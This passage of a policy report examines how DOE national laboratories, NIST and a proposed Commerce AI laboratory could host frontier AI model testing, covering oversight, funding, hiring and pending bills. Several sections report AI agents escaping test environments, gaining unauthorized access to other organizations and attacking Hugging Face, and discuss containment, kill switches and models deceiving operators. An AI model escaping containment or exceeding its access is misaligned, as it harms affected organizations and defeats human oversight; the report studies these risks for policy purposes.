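The commission was less critical of the laboratories' costs than Galvin's task force was. It found that overhead rates at the science and energy laboratories were similar to those at universities. Rates at the weapons laboratories were higher, and the commission attributed this to the special costs of nuclear and security work. It did not judge the laboratories inefficient overall, although other agencies that hired them often found them expensive.

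The commission recommended that DOE and each laboratory agree on a plan of under ten pages each year, after which DOE would let the laboratory carry it out. Laboratories that earned DOE's trust would get more freedom, and the others would stay under closer control. It also wanted a fixed fee for contractors, citing good experience at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. (One of the commissioners, Charles Elachi, directed that laboratory at the time.)

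The commission came closest to comparing contractor-run laboratories with a regular agency when it looked at the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government runs itself. It judged that the laboratory's research was less consistent than that of the best national laboratories and that contractor-run laboratories had more success in recruiting. It suggested that DOE consider hiring a contractor to run this laboratory too. This is only weak evidence for the contractor model, because the commission thought that the laboratory's mixed role had also hurt its research. The laboratory spent just 10% of its money on its own research and most of the rest on work elsewhere, so its director had many other responsibilities.

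The three weapons laboratories have served other national security agencies since the late 1960s, according to CBRNE Central, so one possible reform was to give those agencies a share in governing them. A 2015 study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned against this because each new agency would bring its own congressional committees, blurring lines of authority and funding. The same would probably happen to an AI testing unit at Livermore if DOE, the Commerce Department and the NSA all governed it. They could still pay for its work as customers.

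These reviews are less independent than they look. Augustine also sat on the Lab Commission, which endorsed his panel's advice on budgets. Much of the commission's evidence came from laboratory staff and officials, who had an interest in how much freedom the laboratories got. But the basic finding of excessive control is hard to dismiss, because reviewers with quite different tasks reached similar conclusions over 20 years, and the laboratory directors were still making similar complaints in 2026.

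### Why auditors think the oversight is too weak

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has made almost the opposite complaint. According to its *DOE Project Streamlining* of July 2026, GAO has reported for more than 30 years that DOE does not oversee its site contractors adequately. For two decades, GAO has kept NNSA and DOE's environmental cleanup office on its high-risk list because of how they manage contractors, purchases and programs.

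In January 2026, DOE had 80 active construction and equipment projects costing more than $50 million each at its laboratories and weapons sites. Together they could cost up to $65.5 billion. Many DOE projects are late and over budget. In 2021, NNSA estimated that a plutonium plant in South Carolina would cost up to about $10.65 billion, but it now thinks the cost could reach $25 billion.

Both complaints can be true, because DOE can inspect thousands of small transactions and still fail to control the cost of a large building. The Lab Commission itself wanted DOE to check high-risk activities more carefully and leave routine ones alone. Both sides have also long agreed that the laboratories need clearer direction. In March 1995, a month after Galvin's task force published its findings, GAO's *Alternatives for Clearer Missions and Better Management at the National Laboratories* also described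 unclear missions and poor coordination.

GAO's findings also concern construction and contract management much more than research, so they are weak evidence that DOE would supervise ten AI testers too loosely. But they are a reason for DOE to check how the tests are designed, because counting milestones would not reveal a bad test of a model's knowledge of weapons.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

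The current reforms began in March 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright adopted ideas for giving contractors more authority in a memo titled *Strengthening National Laboratory Efficiency and Mission Execution* (Wright, 2025). *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025) reports that all 17 laboratory directors had suggested changes. The directors praised the memo, but leading Democrats on the committees that fund DOE feared cost overruns and asked GAO to investigate.

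The most contested change lets DOE leave construction projects of up to $300 million to a laboratory director, up from $50 million. About half of the 80 active projects fall below the new limit. The Office of Science has already delegated authority over 20 projects at nine laboratories. GAO accepted that the change might save time and money but noted that it could weaken federal oversight, because the directors work for the contractors. It found that too little time had passed to judge the results, and that DOE had no department-wide way to measure them.

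A small AI team would benefit more from the memo's other changes. Wright told officials to remove rules on pay and benefits from the laboratories' contracts unless the law required them or DOE needed them to monitor its pension liabilities. He also ordered a working group to find faster ways to approve work for outside sponsors and joint research with companies.

DOE announced a broader set of changes in August 2026 and presented them as a response to more than three decades of outside recommendations (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in the California lab's contract.

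After DOE cancels a directive, it still has to amend a laboratory's contract, and the laboratory then has to rewrite its own procedures. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9* lists several of the new orders as taking effect on August 18, five days after the announcement, but Berkeley Lab expected to spend weeks or months revising its policies and training. Many scientists may therefore not have noticed much difference yet.

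### Starting a ten-person testing team

Suppose that Livermore and a regular agency such as NIST each decide to start a ten-person team to test frontier models. Each team costs $6 million a year, made up of $400,000 per person, including benefits and overhead, and $2 million for computing. Four members of each team need security clearances, and the most experienced researchers want salaries of $300,000. These figures are illustrative.

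Livermore's director could start the team with money from the laboratory's own research fund, which comes from a charge on nearly all the work the laboratory does. The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025) lets the energy secretary allow contractor-run laboratories to use up to 6% of their DOE funding this way. For the weapons laboratories, the U.S. Code's *Title 10, §6331* sets a range of 5% to 7% of their DOE funding for national security work.

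The table uses figures from DOE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). Its last column shows how much of each laboratory's work was paid for by outside sponsors, which matters once the seed money runs out.

| Laboratory | Internal research fund | Average per project | Share of fund needed for a $6 million team | Share of costs from sponsors other than DOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $265.4 million | $495,000 | 2.3% | 29% |
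| Los Alamos | $227.3 million | $513,000 | 2.6% | 7% |
| Livermore | $176.8 million | $716,000 | 3.4% | 15% |
| Oak Ridge | $65.4 million | $301,000 | 9.2% | 17% |
| Argonne | $34.2 million | $179,000 | 17.5% | 10% |
| All 17 laboratories | $1,006.8 million | $380,000 | 0.6% | 17% |

Livermore could afford the team, but the team would cost as much as eight of the laboratory's average projects. At four of the smaller laboratories, the team would cost more than the entire fund. A laboratory without a large fund could start with one or two researchers and look for a sponsor.

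The same money also pays for more research than it used to. In 2015 laboratories had to charge overhead to these projects. The Lab Commission calculated that at a laboratory with an 80% overhead rate, a fund set at 6% of a $1 million budget would pay for only about $33,000 of research instead of $60,000. Congress has since banned charging general administrative overhead to the fund, as DOE's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022) explains, although some other indirect charges remain.

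Until August 2026, DOE had to agree to each project before work began. Under DOE's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), its local office now has to approve only the laboratory's overall program. The laboratory must submit a new plan at least every five years. The laboratories gain real authority but perhaps little speed, because both they and DOE had told the Lab Commission that the old approvals were not burdensome.

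The fund can start a team but is not meant to support one permanently. Projects are normally small and last no more than 36 months. A laboratory may not use the fund to add money to work that DOE or another customer already pays for. With some exceptions, it also may not start a project that will need other money to reach its technical goals. Livermore would therefore have to plan a self-contained first study and find a sponsor for the team's later work.

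The regular agency would have to find the $6 million in its appropriation, which is more than half of the NIST center's budget for 2026. If the agency needed new money from Congress, it would probably wait until the next fiscal year or longer. But Congress could give a regular agency a similar fund. It already allows one at the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory, which used it to spend $3.1 million on 33 projects in fiscal 2025.

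The agency could recruit for all ten jobs at once, which would probably take three or four months, given the government's average of 101 days to fill a job. Livermore could move some of its own scientists onto the project within weeks. It could recruit the others from outside without following civil service procedures, probably in two to three months.

DOE's rules have slowed the laboratories too. In comments that DOE published, Kimberly Sawyer, director of Jefferson Lab in Virginia, thought that the looser pay rules and other recent changes could cut the time needed to bring in key staff by up to 40%. This is a prediction from a director praising her sponsor's policy, but a saving near that size would mean that a laboratory's supposed freedom in hiring had been quite limited.

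Livermore has a clearer advantage in pay. The agency could not offer most researchers the $300,000 salary because of the federal pay ceiling. Livermore could, as long as the salary met the rules on what contractors may charge the government and passed an annual audit. It could still lose the best candidates to AI companies, which can offer higher salaries and valuable shares.

Contractor status does little to speed up security clearances, because the government grants them to both contractor and federal employees. The Lab Commission reported in 2015 that the process could take a year or longer. At that pace, four new hires without clearances could begin classified tests about 15 months after an agency started recruiting them.

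Livermore could avoid much of this delay by staffing the work with weapons scientists who already have clearances. An intelligence agency could do the same, but NIST has fewer cleared staff. Livermore could also use its internal fund to pay new recruits for unclassified research while they wait, which is already a common path into the weapons laboratories. Around 2010, such funds supported more than half of the postdoctoral researchers at each of the three weapons laboratories, and roughly half to three-quarters of them later joined the permanent staff.

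Neither host has an obviously quick way to buy new computers. The agency would normally hold a competition or buy through an existing government contract. Livermore has its own purchasing procedures, but its internal fund can pay for general-purpose equipment only if the project clearly needs it and the laboratory has none readily available. A team with a $2 million computing budget would probably start on machines that Livermore already owns. This saves time if the machines suit the models, but otherwise Livermore could face the slow purchasing described in the Los Alamos paper.

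**Work for another sponsor.** Suppose that after two years the NIST center offers Livermore $3 million to test models. The work must follow the rules in DOE's *Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), which go through several steps:

1. NIST states in writing that the agreement meets the laws on buying from other agencies and that, as far as it knows, Livermore will not compete directly with private companies.
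2. A federal contracting officer makes sure that DOE has determined four things: the work fits DOE's and Livermore's missions, does not harm existing programs, does not compete directly with private companies, and will not burden DOE later.
3. The contracting officer certifies this in writing and adds the work and the money to Livermore's contract.

DOE treats making and certifying the determinations as inherently governmental, so it cannot delegate either task to the contractor. A test that required nuclear secrets would meet the rule on competition more easily than a public benchmark would.

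Under the new order, DOE's local office can approve a "master scope of work," which describes a whole class of projects for federal sponsors. Livermore can then decide for itself whether a new project fits that description, as long as it explains its decision in writing. The contracting officer still has to add the money to the contract, but no longer has to approve each project.

The shortcut is least useful for the most sensitive work. Classified projects can use it only with specific approval from a federal security official. An experiment on whether a model helps volunteers make something dangerous would first need the usual approvals for research on people. DOE's intelligence office must approve intelligence-related projects, which could include work for the NSA. A separate order, DOE's *Non-Federal Strategic Partnership Projects* (2026), would cover tests that a company wanted to pay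 for.

The order for federal sponsors sets no deadline for approval. In 2015 other agencies complained that approval took too long, especially at the weapons laboratories, and that a small project usually went through the same process as one worth millions. Outside sponsors still paid for $4.0 billion of the laboratories' work in fiscal 2025, so the process is not prohibitive. But a sponsor that needs results within 30 days would have to arrange the agreement in advance. If the team were at NIST, the center could assign it the same tests without an agreement between agencies.

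### Real freedoms and paper ones

A laboratory's freedom is most reliable in managing staff and starting new research. It can offer salaries that most agencies cannot, move staff with security clearances onto an urgent problem, and study a subject before anyone in Washington has asked for it. Its freedom to decide how to do sponsored work is less secure, because the sponsor can set milestones and spending limits.

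That freedom also varies among laboratories. By 2015 Pacific Northwest and Brookhaven had much better relations with DOE than a decade earlier, so a laboratory can earn more freedom over time. The weapons laboratories had more inspections and slower approvals for outside work, even though they have the strongest claim to test AI models for nuclear risks. The Lab Commission excluded nuclear, high-hazard and classified work from its proposal for lighter rules. An AI team at Livermore would therefore have less freedom in classified testing, which few others can do, than in unclassified research, which universities and regular agencies can also do.

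Laboratories cannot use their new freedom to accept outside work quickly until a local DOE office approves a master scope that covers AI testing. A government that wants a laboratory to test models before release should settle that scope, the clearances and access to a secure computer before the first model arrives.

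## Proposals to put the Energy Department in charge of testing

DOE's laboratories can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees to supply it. Three proposals made since 2023 would give DOE a larger role: a joint project with the leading companies, a research program on AI risk, and a testing program that developers would have to join before releasing a model.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

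Samuel Hammond made the first proposal in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, an essay for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), he argued that normal government procedures were too slow. At the time, forecasters expected a weak form of artificial general intelligence by 2026. Hammond wanted officials to oversee a joint venture that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to join.

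The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and work together on alignment research. The government would build data centers, some cut off from outside networks so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. It would train its own models there for government use and give academic researchers access to large models so they could study how the models work.

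Hammond sorted AI work into three tiers. Companies could continue to work freely on products that used existing models. To develop a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, a company would have to disclose its plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private. The riskiest training runs could take place only in the government's secure data centers. The size of a training run could be the dividing line, but Hammond warned that officials might have to lower it if training became more efficient.

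He expected experts to help negotiate the details. That was wise, because every leading developer built models better than GPT-4 long ago, and the middle tier's original boundary would have barred American companies from publishing the weights of any such model.

Hammond also wanted the government to train models larger than companies could justify commercially, including some that it would deliberately train to behave badly. Officials could then see dangers years before they reached the market. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million, so a budget of several billion dollars would have bought a large lead. By April 2026, however, FAI's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) described a frontier model's weights as the product of billions of dollars of research and investment. A government project would now have to spend far more to stay ahead of the companies.

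Hammond gave little reason in the 2023 essay for making DOE the host. He suggested that DOE's AI office could oversee the data centers because it already promoted trustworthy AI, but he would have accepted another civilian agency, such as NIST, as the home for the project's officials. He cared more about keeping the project "firmly outside the usual regulatory process," since he feared that established industries would capture a regulator and that licensing would hurt open-source developers. This is hard to reconcile with his plan, because a body that can forbid a company to train a model outside a government building is a regulator, whatever its legal form.

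### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a much milder proposal, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, in July 2024. It would have authorized FASST, DOE's large AI plan of that year, and included a program on AI risk, but it would not have required companies to do anything.

The bill began with findings on why DOE was suited to the work. The 17 national laboratories employed more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, with decades of experience in advanced computing. DOE had long built the country's leading supercomputers, and NNSA ran classified ones to maintain the nuclear arsenal. Scientists at 34 DOE research facilities produced huge amounts of data, and NNSA had the world's best data on nuclear weapons. The sponsors called DOE's data "a unique asset to rapidly develop frontier AI models."

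These are mostly reasons for DOE to build AI. Only one finding dealt directly with testing. It cited President Biden's AI order, which had given the energy secretary a leading role in developing testbeds and assessing AI applications. Trump later revoked the order.

Manchin argued at a September 2024 hearing that the government had already paid for the laboratories' buildings, computers and staff, so it made sense to use them instead of duplicating them elsewhere (transcript in Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). He added that companies could not replace public research in fields without an established commercial market, such as nuclear security.

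The risk program would have begun with a list of dangers relevant to DOE's missions. The bill required the list to cover models that could produce classified information, help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or write malicious software. It also had to cover models that deceive their operators or act on their own against people's intentions. DOE would therefore have had a legal mandate to study loss of control, which its laboratories appear to have studied little.

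The original bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, with at least 10% for education and training and at least $30 million a year for each of at least eight new AI centers at the laboratories. It set no minimum for the risk program, so an energy secretary who cared mainly about using AI for science could have given the program very little.

That November the committee sent the full Senate an amended version, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). It kept the risk program and the centers but dropped the $2.4 billion and the minimum for each center. Congress still has to appropriate the money for a program it authorizes, but a stated sum makes the program harder to neglect. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

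DOE could already test models without the bill. Helena Fu, who directed its office for emerging technologies, told the hearing that NNSA had been evaluating open and proprietary models for some time. DOE was also preparing an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, as the NIST center was then called. The bill would mainly have expanded this work and made it more permanent.

The amended version also addressed spying. According to its findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia. A new section required DOE's counterintelligence office to advise the laboratories about risky visitors. At the hearing, the policy researcher Divyansh Kaushik said DOE was ahead of other agencies on research security, but he thought current policies did not adequately protect commercially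 valuable research that laboratories do with companies. An unreleased frontier model would be an extreme example of what he wanted to protect.

### Testing as a condition of release

In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley, a former member of Manchin's committee, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement would stop a secretary from extending the law to small developers without Congress's consent, but it would also make it hard to lower the threshold quickly when training methods improve, the problem Hammond had foreseen.

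Developers would have to take part in a new DOE program and, on request, provide whatever it needed. This could include:

- the model's code and weights
- the data used to train it
- the software through which it runs
- details of its training and design

DOE would offer standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers a model escaping human control or deceiving its operators, and the risk of a foreign adversary or terrorist group turning a model into a weapon. It also covers threats to critical infrastructure and serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets. DOE's laboratories are well placed to test for some of these dangers, but they have no special expertise in labor markets.

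The testers would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and their jailbreaks would have to be at least as strong as those they expect in the real world. Where feasible, independent assessors would run their own classified tests. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks DOE found.

The bill sets these deadlines, counted from the day it becomes law:

- **90 days:** DOE sets up the program.
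- **360 days:** the secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and then updates it at least once a year.
- **Seven years:** the program ends unless Congress renews it.

The first deadline is shorter than the government's average time to fill a job, so DOE would have to start with existing staff. The bill also authorizes no money for the work.

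A developer that refused to take part, withheld material or released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum.

But once a developer has taken part and provided what DOE asked for, it may release the model even if the test results are alarming. The bill does not define what taking part involves or limit how long DOE may spend on a test, so an official could delay a release by continuing to ask for material. A developer that released the model anyway would risk the daily fine.

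The sponsors presented the program partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. In FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, Hawley said it would better inform Congress and the public about AI's risks, and Blumenthal accused companies of rushing unsafe products to market. The program would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, potentially including nationalization.

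Senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar program in a broad draft bill in March 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes mandatory testing at DOE in one part and a permanent legal basis for the NIST center in another. FAI objected that the draft never explains why the government needs both. FAI thought the NIST center was the more natural home because it already had relationships with the developers and the laboratories.

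### Combining research with regulation

The 2024 bill would have kept DOE in a research role. The 2025 bill would also let DOE keep a model off the market if the developer did not cooperate. This added power weakens some of the best arguments for choosing DOE.

Scientists at Livermore could test a model, but deciding whether its developer had broken the law is an inherently governmental function. The officials making that decision would need to understand the tests well enough to defend it in court, and DOE would have to recruit them under ordinary federal rules. The laboratories' freedom to pay well would therefore not help DOE hire the people with the most power over companies.

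DOE would also have conflicting goals. It wants AI companies as partners in the Genesis Mission, and its laboratories depend on their models. The energy secretary could have to decide whether to fine OpenAI while also wanting its help with fusion research.

Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress passed a law splitting the commission, which moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the laboratories to a research agency that later became part of DOE. Giving DOE power over AI releases would partly reverse that separation, though for a different technology.

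There is still a good reason to keep research and regulation close together. A regulator without its own scientists has to rely on what companies tell it and may not notice when a test has become too easy. But the scientists do not have to work for the regulator, since a separate agency could make the decisions and pay the laboratories for tests, much as other federal sponsors already do. The 2025 bill leaves this option open by requiring the secretary's plan for Congress to suggest any changes to federal oversight that may be needed, such as a new office or agency.

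Compulsory testing might lead companies to share less with the government. FAI argued that the creation of the NIST center had settled the debate over whether to require testing, and called the voluntary system a "healthy equilibrium." Developers trust the center partly because it can't punish them. A company dealing with an agency that can block its models has more reason to answer only the questions it is asked, and might even avoid running a test if it would have to hand over a bad result.

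This risk is plausible, but its size is a guess because no American agency has yet had such powers over AI models. It should be smaller under the 2025 bill than under true licensing, because a bad test result would not block a release. But companies would still know that DOE had to recommend a permanent system within a year, possibly one with licenses, and that their test results would help shape it.

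FAI's other main objection was that giving the government model weights creates another place to steal them from. It counted 159 successful intrusions at DOE between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into business networks at DOE and NNSA in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached the NNSA plant in Kansas City that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

These incidents are a reason to worry about DOE's networks, but they do not show that thieves could reach a model on an isolated classified computer. The bill does not specify where DOE must keep the weights. Congress could remove much of the risk by requiring isolated storage, or by letting DOE test a model on the developer's computers when it does not need a copy.

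Supporters of compulsory testing can reply that a company may withdraw access it has given voluntarily. The NIST center's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have survived a change of administration, but no publicly known result from the center has stopped a developer's major release. A company that faced this could end its agreement, and a new developer does not have to sign one. Hawley and Blumenthal made a broader version of this argument in September 2026, when they wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

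The reply is strong on access to the model itself, because a law can force companies to hand over weights, including those that would rather not take part. A law is much less useful for learning about an engineer's private suspicion that a model behaves strangely in some unusual situation, because DOE would not know to ask. A mandate would therefore make access more reliable but might make cooperation worse. For this reason, the 2025 bill's separation of access from approval is probably its best feature, and a permanent licensing system could end that separation.

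### The bills after the break-ins

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic warned that its models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations. Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill that September.

Their bill might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Its ban on release applies only when a developer gives access to a model outside the developer's own custody, and OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. A developer's duties under the bill begin earlier, when it takes steps to start a training run, so DOE could perhaps have examined the models in time. But the bill does not require a developer to wait for DOE's tests before using a model internally.

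The new bill that responded most directly to the attack on Hugging Face would give authority to the Department of Homeland Security rather than the Energy Department. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed that AI companies build a way to shut down their systems. Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the attack.

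Homeland Security makes sense for this task. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, already helps organizations deal with network attacks, and a shutdown order has to come from officials. DOE's greatest strength, nuclear expertise, would help little when an agent is spreading through computer systems. But after its staff losses, CISA would probably need more people to take on the work.

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on the same day, relies on independent auditors instead. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes these audits, along with incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk, and duties that depend on the developer's size. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the sponsors took the original text from a broader bill, the Great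 American AI Act, so the attack probably did not inspire it. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add rules on containing models because of the attack.

The break-ins strengthen Hammond's case most on containment. A model on a computer with no outside connection could not have reached Hugging Face, and a weapons laboratory could host experiments on such a computer without any power over releases.

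In September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the most powerful version of gatekeeping under discussion, a bill that would let the government block models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) attributes these terms to a Reuters report that relied on unnamed sources. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

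Cruz described the talks as dealing with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, which gives DOE a claim to part of the work. But he chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the Commerce Department and its NIST center. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also went to that committee, whereas Manchin's bill went to the energy committee, which he chaired. Committees often prefer to give new work to agencies they oversee, so DOE could find it harder to get the leading role.

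Interest in legislation continued through the autumn. In October, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A bill in November proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The next day, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety and promised "targeted" measures (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

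None of this has given DOE new powers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation with regulation, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and Hawley and Blumenthal would then have to reintroduce theirs.

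## A proposed national AI laboratory for the Commerce Department

The Senate bills relied on laboratories that DOE already has. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, instead proposes that the Commerce Department create a new AI laboratory. A university or nonprofit would run it as an FFRDC. The proposal is the fullest published case for combining a public mission with private flexibility in AI research.

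### From Commerce's duties to a new laboratory

The argument begins with the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which nearly two-fifths of the recommendations involve the Commerce Department. The department must develop ways to evaluate models, find their security risks, shape international standards and promote exports of American AI. The plan also calls for the department to recruit leading researchers and support work on interpretability (understanding how a model produces its answers), control and robustness. The federation points out that these duties depend on the same knowledge. To lead the writing of international standards, officials need tests that other countries trust, and deciding which models or chips need export controls takes people who understand both.

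On hiring, the federation says that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal pay ceiling in total compensation, and senior researchers receive five times the ceiling or more. At the 2026 ceiling of $197,200, that is about $394,000 for new PhDs and $986,000 or more for senior researchers. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, similarly calls federal pay a fraction of what companies offer even to median AI talent.

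A contractor can pay more, but the federation does not expect pay alone to attract researchers. Many senior researchers in industry have to follow their company's agenda and get few chances to do fundamental work they can publish. It says many of the best have looked for university posts despite much lower salaries. A laboratory that offered the freedom of a university and a public purpose might attract researchers who would never join the civil service.

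The laboratory would do long-term research and quickly evaluate new models, including foreign ones. Its relationship with Commerce would follow the usual FFRDC pattern. One of the federation's examples is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which Caltech runs for NASA. After the National Academies recommended a Mars sample-return mission in 2011, NASA decided on a new rover, Perseverance, and had JPL build and operate it. At Commerce, the NIST center would oversee the new laboratory and exchange staff with it.

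### Two sizes, and what the money would buy

The federation proposes two versions of the laboratory. The smaller, a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is about the scale of the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST. The prototype could not do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to Commerce, but it could show whether the idea works.

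The federation gives no budget for the full laboratory but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department. The institute has about 700 staff and spends about $130 million a year. Neither version of the laboratory would train large models from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most evaluation work uses models that already exist, so the computing would cost millions of dollars a year.

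The comparison with the Software Engineering Institute weakens the pay argument. The institute's budget is about $186,000 per employee, which has to cover benefits, buildings and equipment as well as salaries. The average salary must therefore be well below the federal ceiling, though some senior researchers probably earn much more than the average. The federation writes that an FFRDC can "recruit competitively from the same pools as industry" but gives no pay figures from any existing center.

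The table shows how many people $130 million would support at different levels of pay. It assumes that each employee costs $155,000 in benefits and overhead on top of pay, roughly what IFP's estimate for the NIST center implies. It leaves out large computing bills.

| Average pay | Cost per employee | Staff for $130 million |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling: $197,200 | $352,000 | 370 |
| New PhD at an AI company: $394,000 | $549,000 | 240 |
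| Senior researcher at an AI company: $986,000 | $1.14 million | 110 |

A real laboratory would have many support staff on ordinary salaries, but on this budget it could not both employ 700 people and pay its researchers what industry does.

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 also limits what most contractors can charge the government for one employee's compensation. The limit was set at $487,000 a year and rises with wages, and agencies may make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers. An operator could therefore match an offer to a new PhD, but would probably need an exception or private money to match an offer to a senior researcher. The FFRDC form thus narrows the pay gap, especially for junior staff, but does not close it.

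Contractors would also find it easier to recruit from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often pay partly in stock. A researcher who joins the government may have to sell that stock, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that contractors' employees generally do not. However, a tester who owns OpenAI stock has a reason to go easy on an OpenAI model whoever the employer is, so the laboratory would need a similar rule for its testers and would lose some of this advantage.

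### Would researchers really be free to publish?

If pay cannot close the gap, the proposal depends heavily on freedom. Freedom could plausibly attract researchers, since people do leave well-paid jobs for universities. But the laboratory, unlike a university, would have a government sponsor, and Commerce would write its agreement and pay for its work. The department's NIST center reportedly received an order in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on leading models. The FFRDC form would not prevent a similar order to the laboratory, although a contractor might resist it more easily than a civil servant.

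Confidentiality would also limit what researchers could publish. A researcher who tests an unreleased model will learn things that the developer does not want made public, and results on biological weapons may be too dangerous to publish. The laboratory could still promise freedom to publish on interpretability and testing methods, which is probably what most of these researchers want. To make the promise credible, Commerce would have to put it in the sponsoring agreement before the operator started recruiting.

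### Founding the laboratory

In an appendix, the federation explains how the federal rules for creating an FFRDC would apply to Commerce. The department would publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement policy office would review the plan. Commerce would also have to choose an operator, sign an agreement with it and seek steady funding from Congress.

The federation argues that no existing center has the right mission to meet Commerce's need. The Software Engineering Institute knows a great deal about AI but works on defense. MITRE's center for NIST works on cybersecurity. Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley use AI mainly to speed up science. Companies and universities do some of the research, but not all that Commerce needs, and companies do not have to act in the public interest.

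These are reasonable descriptions of what the centers do now, but the centers might be able to do other work. A sponsor can assign new work to an FFRDC within its mission, and MITRE's center already belongs to NIST. As the federation would point out, general evaluation of AI models goes well beyond cybersecurity, but that does not rule out starting a small AI team at MITRE's center on the security questions that the two fields share.

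A sponsor also needs its own experts to judge an FFRDC's work, so the laboratory would not replace the NIST center. The federation would have the center judge the laboratory's work, but the center's small staff would struggle to oversee hundreds of contractor researchers while continuing their own tests.

Founding an FFRDC takes about 18 months. The government published its first notice for the NIST cybersecurity center on April 22, 2013, and awarded the contract to MITRE on September 24, 2014. The Department of Homeland Security announced an engineering center in April 2008 and chose MITRE to run it in 2009. If Congress required the new laboratory by law, Commerce could skip the 90 days of notices, but choosing an operator and negotiating a contract would still take most of the 18 months.

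If Commerce had published its first notice in August 2025, right after the AI Action Plan, the laboratory would open around February 2027 on this schedule. That is after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the later creation of the NSA's testing program, and the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. The laboratory's first employees would then need time to build tests and negotiate with developers. The smaller version would not avoid the delay, because it would need the same approvals.

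This delay is a serious weakness for rapid evaluation. It matters less for research on how models work, which will still be necessary in 2027 and which no other American host has taken on at scale. The laboratory therefore makes most sense as a home for long-term research, while institutions that are already open handle urgent testing.

### Mission creep and renewals

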